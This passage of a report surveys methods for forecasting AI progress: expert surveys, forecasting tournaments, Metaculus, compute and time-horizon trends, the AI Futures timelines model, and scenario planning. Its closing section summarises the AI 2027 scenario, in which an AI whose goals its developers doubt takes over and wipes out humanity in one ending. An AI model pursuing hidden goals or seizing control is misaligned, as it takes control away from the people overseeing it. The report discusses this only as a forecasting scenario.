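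Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast moved from 2164 to 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts in 2023 is therefore hard to explain.

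Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so slow adoption by businesses, which Sarma and colleagues suggest as part of the reason, is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that people asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last automated. That may have brought the hardest cases to mind, which would be a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented.

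The survey showed another framing effect. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the probability of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The rest gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 in the second's, though only the framing of the question differed.

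Researchers probably did change their minds between 2022 and 2023, since the shift appeared in answers to both questions and ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, but the size of the change is much less certain. For 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the predicted dates moved earlier by one year on average. The date for full automation moved earlier by 48 years, after moving later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022. Most people have never had reason to form a firm opinion about the 2100s, so their answers can swing by decades even when little has changed.

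The survey's figures on risk have changed less. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median answers to three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent loss of control were 5 or 10 percent. These results are good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but weak evidence about the actual risk, because the respondents are, as Grace and colleagues put it, "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

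Earlier AI predictions give some reason for that caution. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected decades of these predictions and found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its respondents had not seen AI agents do a day's work when they made their forecasts, so anyone who quotes the 2047 date should also give the year of the survey.

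### Scoring a forecast

Tournaments, unlike most surveys, reward people for being right, so they need a way to score probabilities. They usually use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 3 percent chance scores (1 − 0.03)², or about 0.94, and someone who gave it 10 percent scores 0.81. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0009 and 0.01.

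Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe rather than exaggerating. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

A single event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty events a 3 percent chance and another gives each 10 percent. If one event happens, the first forecaster does slightly better, with an average Brier score of 0.048 against 0.050 (lower is better). If two happen, the second does better, with 0.090 against 0.095. Judges need many resolved questions before such small differences mean anything, and the questions should not all depend on the same trend, because then they provide little more evidence than one question would.

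The score is almost useless for judging forecasts of very unlikely disasters. If one person puts the risk of extinction at 0.4 percent and another puts it at 3 percent, their scores will differ by less than a thousandth of a point if humanity survives, and no one will be left to calculate them if it doesn't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on this kind of disaster. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had scored unusually well at forecasting short-term questions, mostly about politics and world events. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups would come to agree, given enough time and good reason to listen to each other.

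Rose Hadshar and the institute describe four months of work in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they could read another team's arguments. They could win prizes for accuracy and for writing explanations that persuaded others. Accuracy prizes for questions about 2100 could not be awarded for decades, so the organisers also had participants predict one another's answers.

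They didn't converge. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risk | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% |

The AI experts' estimate was eight times that of the superforecasters. Each group had read the other's arguments and had money at stake, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain the gap. Selection probably explains some of it, though that doesn't show which group is right. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where it is usually right to assume that things will go on much as before, and that habit could mislead them about a technology without precedent.

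The near-term questions provided a partial test of the forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results in September 2025. Across all the resolved questions, neither group was clearly more accurate, so the results gave no strong reason to prefer one group's estimates of long-term risk. Both groups, however, underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given about a 2 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Their Brier scores on this question were close to the 0.94 and 0.81 of the earlier example, so the experts did better, though they too had thought the result unlikely.

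The experts' advantage on AI is consistent with a comparison of forecaster groups by the writer Benjamin Todd. But it doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction, because someone can know how fast machines are learning mathematics without knowing whether people will be able to control them.

Who takes part in a survey matters at least as much as its rules. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran an open survey of forecasts for 2025, and the people who answered tended to expect human-level machines soon. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* connects the survey with a worldview in which AI soon automates AI research.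 People with that worldview forecast benchmarks well in 2025, but the same group would have been badly wrong in a year when progress stalled.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasts from a one-time tournament soon go out of date. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people roughly every month. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

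The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel members repeatedly, so it can tell whether people have changed their minds or the average has moved because different people responded. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked the panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI Impacts could not have made this comparison because it drew a new sample for each survey.

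In the same wave, the eighth, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than the 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

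The experts forecast a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, on the condition that it arrives at all. Reporting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. An expert who shares that forecast and gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century gives it only a 40 percent chance by 2050. For even odds overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), so the unconditional median probably falls in the late 2050s. A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance", which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

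The institute made a more serious mistake of this kind in 2025. It reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario fitted best. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected about a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23 percent. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

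When a panel will settle a question by vote, nobody has to write a perfect definition of AGI. But forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and the panel may have different members in 2050.

LEAP's forecasters have repeatedly underestimated short-term AI progress. In the fourth wave, experts expected the best score on a coding benchmark to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In the eighth wave, experts forecast the length of software tasks that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes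 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability that AI will cause one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Such conditional forecasts are more useful to a government than a single number, because they indicate how much could depend on the speed of development. They don't prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same amount, since worlds with slow and fast progress may also differ in other ways. The tenth wave was about benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among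 the possible gains from rapid progress.

### Metaculus and the small print

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus at any time, and the site shows how the combined forecast changes from day to day. This costs less and is quicker than using a panel. Each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Forecasters predict whether these criteria will be met, even if the question's title suggests something different.

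Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. The weaker version requires a single system that can pass a form of the Turing test, answer tricky questions about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version requires a system that can pass a longer and harder Turing test, pass tests of general knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A system could do all of this and still be unable to run a hospital ward or a sales department for a year. Anyone who defines AGI as AI that can do most people's jobs should therefore expect it later than the Metaculus forecasts, perhaps much later.

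The site's forecasts still show how opinion has moved. Grace and colleagues cite a median forecast of 2039 from 2023 and 2031 from 2025. The criteria stayed the same, so a change in definition can't explain the shift, though it may partly reflect who was using the site.

The criteria for resolving a forecast can also be too narrow. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. The ruling was correct under the criteria, but a minister interested in whether governments would step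 in to restrict powerful AI would have learned more from the order itself.

### AI systems as forecasters

Some of the forecasters are now AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, a test whose questions nobody can yet answer when the models make their forecasts. GPT-4, from 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better), and GPT-4.5, from 2025, had 0.101. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

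Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. A new round in which people and machines answer the same questions would settle the dispute. Even a clear win for the machines would only cover questions that resolve fairly soon, and nobody has yet shown that skill at those questions, in people or machines, carries over to questions about 2050.

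### Which method to use

The Delphi method suits questions where a few people have relevant knowledge and their reasons matter more than the final number. A health ministry might use it to find out what could stop hospitals from adopting AI. A Delphi study takes months, and the organiser's choice of panel can unintentionally decide the result. An institute should therefore publish how it chose the members and invite some who are likely to disagree.

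A large survey is the right way to find out what a profession believes, for example to show legislators how common a worry is. The organisers should keep the wording identical from year to year and ask important questions in at least two ways. If the two versions produce dates 69 years apart, reporting a single date would mislead people.

Tournaments work best on questions that resolve within a year or two, because the organisers can then score the answers and give more weight to accurate forecasters. For questions that take longer to resolve, an institute can ask about steps along the way. People who disagree about whether AI will automate AI research by 2030, for example, should also expect different benchmark scores, prices and hiring decisions in 2027. A standing panel like LEAP can follow such steps as they happen, but it needs steady funding and members who stay interested.

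An institute with little money can post its own question on a forecasting platform. Most of the work is writing the criteria for resolving it. Before publishing the criteria, staff can invent half a dozen borderline outcomes, such as an AI that passes the test but costs a million dollars an hour to run, and have two colleagues decide separately whether each would count. If the colleagues disagree, the forecasters will too, and the median forecast will combine answers to two different questions.

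## Extrapolating trends and modelling timelines

Institutes that work from measurements track something that has grown steadily, such as the computing power developers use to train AI models, and calculate when the trend will reach a level they care about. They have to show this calculation, whereas survey respondents can give a date without explaining it. The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about which trend to extend, how far to extend it, and how much AI will speed it up by doing some of the research.

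### Epoch AI's figures on computing power

Developers improve their models partly by training them with more computing power. The amount used for notable models doubles about every five months, according to a figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that appears in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power went into individual models and counts chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match. A single company can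 expand its capacity faster than the world total for a while by spending more. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

The estimates for individual models are much less reliable than the chip counts. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that they can be off by a factor of 30, which is about two years of growth at a five-month doubling time. For almost all the leading models of the past year, researchers can't make even a crude estimate. Ritchie explains that this matters for forecasts because the time it takes to build chip factories and power grids will limit progress if it comes mainly from computing power. Progress could go much faster if it comes mainly from better ways of designing and training models.

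### METR's time horizons

To measure what AI models can do, METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can work on its own. An AI also doesn't necessarily succeed half the time on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an engineer who knows the code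 might finish a two-hour task much faster.

In METR's original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) estimated the time horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the change in tasks, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set. The change also lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent.

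The best models are now nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

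### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d).

The time needed to reach a target task length is the number of doublings from the current length, h₀, multiplied by the doubling time, d. If an AI can do one-hour tasks and the target is a working month, about 167 hours, it needs 7.4 doublings, since 2 to the power 7.4 is about 167. That takes 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 months if it takes four.

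| Goal, starting from one hour | Doublings | Months if d = 7 | Months if d = 4 | Months if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 77 | 44 | 33 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 12.6 | 88 | 50 | 38 |

METR's data could support any of these doubling times, depending on which years a forecaster includes, and using the shortest instead of the longest more than halves the predicted wait. The prediction also depends on what length of task corresponds to replacing a software engineer, which nobody knows. Choosing a year of work instead of a month adds 11 to 25 months.

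The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate from February 2026. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year at a four-month doubling time. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had extended the trend and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had reached an estimated 12 hours, half the horizon she forecast.

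The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending and can't grow so quickly. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores had shown no such slowdown by November 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

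Another reason for caution, a statistical one, is that the formula treats every doubling as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had time horizons of a few minutes in early 2024, so some of the fast growth since then probably came from passing through this easier range.

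### The Biological Anchors model

In 2020, no AI could do software tasks long enough to make a useful trend. Cotra's Biological Anchors model, written that year for Open Philanthropy, instead used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. These comparisons included the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up and the far larger amount performed over the whole of evolution. Cotra then projected when chips would be cheap enough, algorithms efficient enough and budgets large enough for someone to pay for the training.

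Cotra's median date was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson moved it to 2043 by accounting for the help that AI would give to AI research, and even that now looks late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The biological comparisons have held up surprisingly well. Much of the error came from Cotra's assumption that researchers would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two or three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models they halved it about every eight months.

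### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. Automated Coder is the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

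The model's main quantity is "effective compute", training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a way to get the same result with half as much, its effective compute quadruples. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. At first, its developers based this estimate on time horizons. They chose the horizon such an AI would have, estimated how horizons rise with effective compute, and used that relationship to find the amount needed.

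The rest of the model is a loop. Better AI writes code faster, so a company can run more experiments, and it helps choose which experiments are worth running, a skill called "research taste". The experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and produce a better AI. The need for chips to run experiments slows the loop, and so does the growing difficulty of finding good ideas as researchers use up the easy ones. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities gives a range of dates.

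### The revisions of December, April and August

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, which the team had built for its scenario AI 2027. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a large part of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, an assumption that later proved weak.

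Three months later, in April 2026, the dates moved back towards the present. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list four reasons:

- They adopted METR's new set of tasks.
- They added data from newly tested models.
- They shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
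- Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the task length an Automated Coder must handle 80 percent of the time from three years to one.

The last change was a judgement about a single model, and at a four-month doubling time it shortens the forecast by about six months. Even so, a steady trend wouldn't reach the shorter goal by mid-2028. In spring 2026 the best models had an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours, more than ten doublings short of a working year. At four months each, those doublings would take until late 2029. The mid-2028 median therefore depends on growth speeding up, which the timelines model allows through both the research loop and an assumption that each doubling may come faster than the last.

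By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead considered time horizons a weak basis for the model. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It also says that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which can change the predicted date enormously. The update added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder: revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

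They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, and their simplified model needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and would put the milestone in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, as in the full model, adds less than four months. With time horizons, reasonable people can choose requirements that shift the date by far more than that.

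The weak point is the estimate of present uplift, because every source for it has a problem. METR (2026) measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the result downwards. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and warned that people are bad at answering this kind of question. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that this implied an uplift of more than 2 for research as a whole, but some METR colleagues disagreed.

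Lifland and colleagues reply that if employees always exaggerate by about the same amount, their answers can still show how fast the uplift is growing. In seven months the answers rose from 1.25 to 4, so the extra speed doubled more than three times. This supports their estimate of the doubling time, but not of the starting point. If the true uplift in August was 1.2 rather than 2, the simple calculation gives May 2029, a year later.

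In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The ranges were far wider than the gaps between these dates. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after October 2070. The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that their three methods gave similar dates. But they had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

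### November 2026

The next revision came less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

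In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Taking 80 percent of a doubling in multiplicative terms gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of AI 2027.

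The factor of 1.7 or 2 applies to overall progress, and researchers would have to be working faster by more than that to produce it, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms each account for half of normal progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

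Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift by a factor of about 12. The match is encouraging, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about how much experiments matter would change it a lot.

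All the authors of the November revision now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They used several methods:

- A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027.
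- An exponential extension of the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027.
- The full model gives February 2027, if they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November.

The February date is the least trustworthy. Hardly any of the original runs fitted the new evidence, so the date is based on what happened next in the few that did. This is a reasonable way to update the model if its structure is right. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November's figure only because they combine extreme values, and their results for 2027 mean little. The date also moved later when runs had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

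### Why the model missed

The team considered both wrong parameter values and wrong structure, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and came to no strong conclusion. One of its main candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that has nearly reached the Automated Coder level. Two other details fit the explanation that, in December 2025, the team underestimated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. The runs that matched the evidence usually had AI with better research taste, about as good as a median human researcher's by September 2026. Also, each point gained on Epoch AI's index must recently have been adding more to research speed than earlier points did.

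Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages and is most surprised by the first, where a moderate gain in ability produced a large gain in research labour. He is less sure about the second, in which labour becomes useful research. The doubling rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent faster progress, but the shortage could still begin to slow progress later. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he is unsure whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. AI Futures is more confident that it will.

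### Objections to the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks behind these forecasts are far removed from real work. Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs inside the companies. For September 2026, an extension of METR's trend puts the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

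This is a serious objection to reading a horizon as a description of a job, which METR itself warns against. The gap is less dramatic for two reasons. Some tasks that employees give an AI may be impossible as described, and if more than a fifth are, no AI can reach 80 percent success at any task length. Naam also notes that Anthropic, the company behind the November revision, has not released comparable data, so its models may be further ahead.

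Another criticism is that the forecasters' modelling choices determine the dates. In one version of the model behind AI 2027, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, any number of doublings will take less than 40 months in total. A forecaster who makes that assumption will therefore predict superhuman coding within 40 months, whether it requires AI to complete tasks that represent a month of work or a thousand years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objected that the team had presented the scenario as the product of rigorous modelling, with five research appendices and code, although 2027 was not the median forecast of any of its authors. The authors have since published their parameters separately and let visitors to the model's website change them. Sceptics can now see which choices produce an early date,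 but they still can't tell from the model whether those choices are right.

Few people outside the team have tested the model. A METR researcher published a simplified version, according to METR (2026). Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the main assumptions of such models and compare their output with events, as people do with climate models. For now, only a small group does this work. Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, works at METR and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her November article. Davidson, who revised Biological Anchors, also supplied one of the methods in the November forecast. These people criticise each other openly and often disagree, but they may still overlook the same problems.

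None of these institutes can publish the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI, so readers have to take on trust the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of it. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which is better than a company's unsupported claim. Still, the figure that moved the forecasts by a year or more came from one company and had a range of 1.3 to 3. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times and 80 percent of that increase was due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up was about 1.2 times. An institute that uses METR's estimate should publish the dates implied by the low, middle and high values.

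## Writing scenarios and running exercises

Institutes write scenarios to work out how governments, rival companies or employers will react to the automation of AI research, because a timeline model can only estimate when it will happen. Some institutes write several scenarios and ask how a plan would fare in each, without saying which is most likely. Others write out only the course of events they consider most likely, in enough detail that anyone can later check it against what happened.

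### Preparing for several futures

At RAND, Herman Kahn imagined, move by move, how a crisis might grow into a nuclear war, so that officials could find decisions they hadn't thought about. At Shell, Pierre Wack separated what was uncertain from what was already on its way. In 1985 he gave the example of heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which the cities downstream can expect a flood within days. The Institute for the Future has often given its clients four contrasting stories, taken from the futurist Jim Dator, about growth, constraint, collapse and transformation.

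A common way to build a set of scenarios starts with a decision that somebody has to make. Staff list the drivers, or forces that could affect how the decision turns out. Any driver whose course is nearly certain goes into every scenario. From the rest, they choose the two that matter most and are hardest to predict, and combine two outcomes of each to get four scenarios. Then they write a page or so about each and test the plan against all four.

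Suppose a European health service is about to sign a ten-year contract with one American AI company, whose models would read scans and write up consultations. The drivers include the quality of AI models, their price, the law on medical mistakes, patients' trust and the ageing of the population. Ageing is nearly certain, so every scenario includes it. The staff choose two things to vary between scenarios, the speed of AI progress and whether Europeans can still use the best American models. Access might have seemed an odd choice before June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

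| | Access stays open | Governments restrict access |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | The contract works much as intended | The service loses its supplier, but other models are nearly as good |
| AI improves quickly | Rival models soon overtake the one in the contract | Hospitals have reorganised around AI that they can no longer use |

The ten-year contract does well in only one of the four futures. A three-year contract, with records in a format any supplier can read, would cost more in that future and do better in the others. The worst case is at the bottom right, where hospitals may have stopped training radiologists, so the service might also pay to keep enough radiologists to cope without AI for a few months. The staff can reach these conclusions without assigning probabilities to the futures.

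Planners also need to know when to revise the plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers. For example, planners should revisit any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI completes software projects of several weeks unaided or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Scenarios built on two drivers leave out a great deal. The Government Office for Science used six uncertainties for its British scenarios. Even with only two possible outcomes for each, there would be 64 combinations, so staff used research and expert judgement to choose five that were coherent and distinct. They left out any action by the British government so that a minister can add a policy and see what it changes. They also expect the real future to contain elements of each scenario.

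The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios in *The future of AI*. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. CFG staff drafted the scenarios and revised them after structured feedback from outside experts.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on existential risk, argues for considering several scenarios because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. That is a good reason to do so. But when a set includes both a scenario where AI progress stalls and one where it accelerates sharply, almost any outcome will resemble one of the scenarios, and the writers will learn little about how good their judgement was.

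### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future, with dates, in which an invented company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, AI agents look impressive in theory but bungle real tasks. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's Agent-4 are doing AI research at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the company has reason to doubt that Agent-4 shares its goals. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite these doubts, and AI takes over and wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and builds something safer.

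The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material to make it readable.

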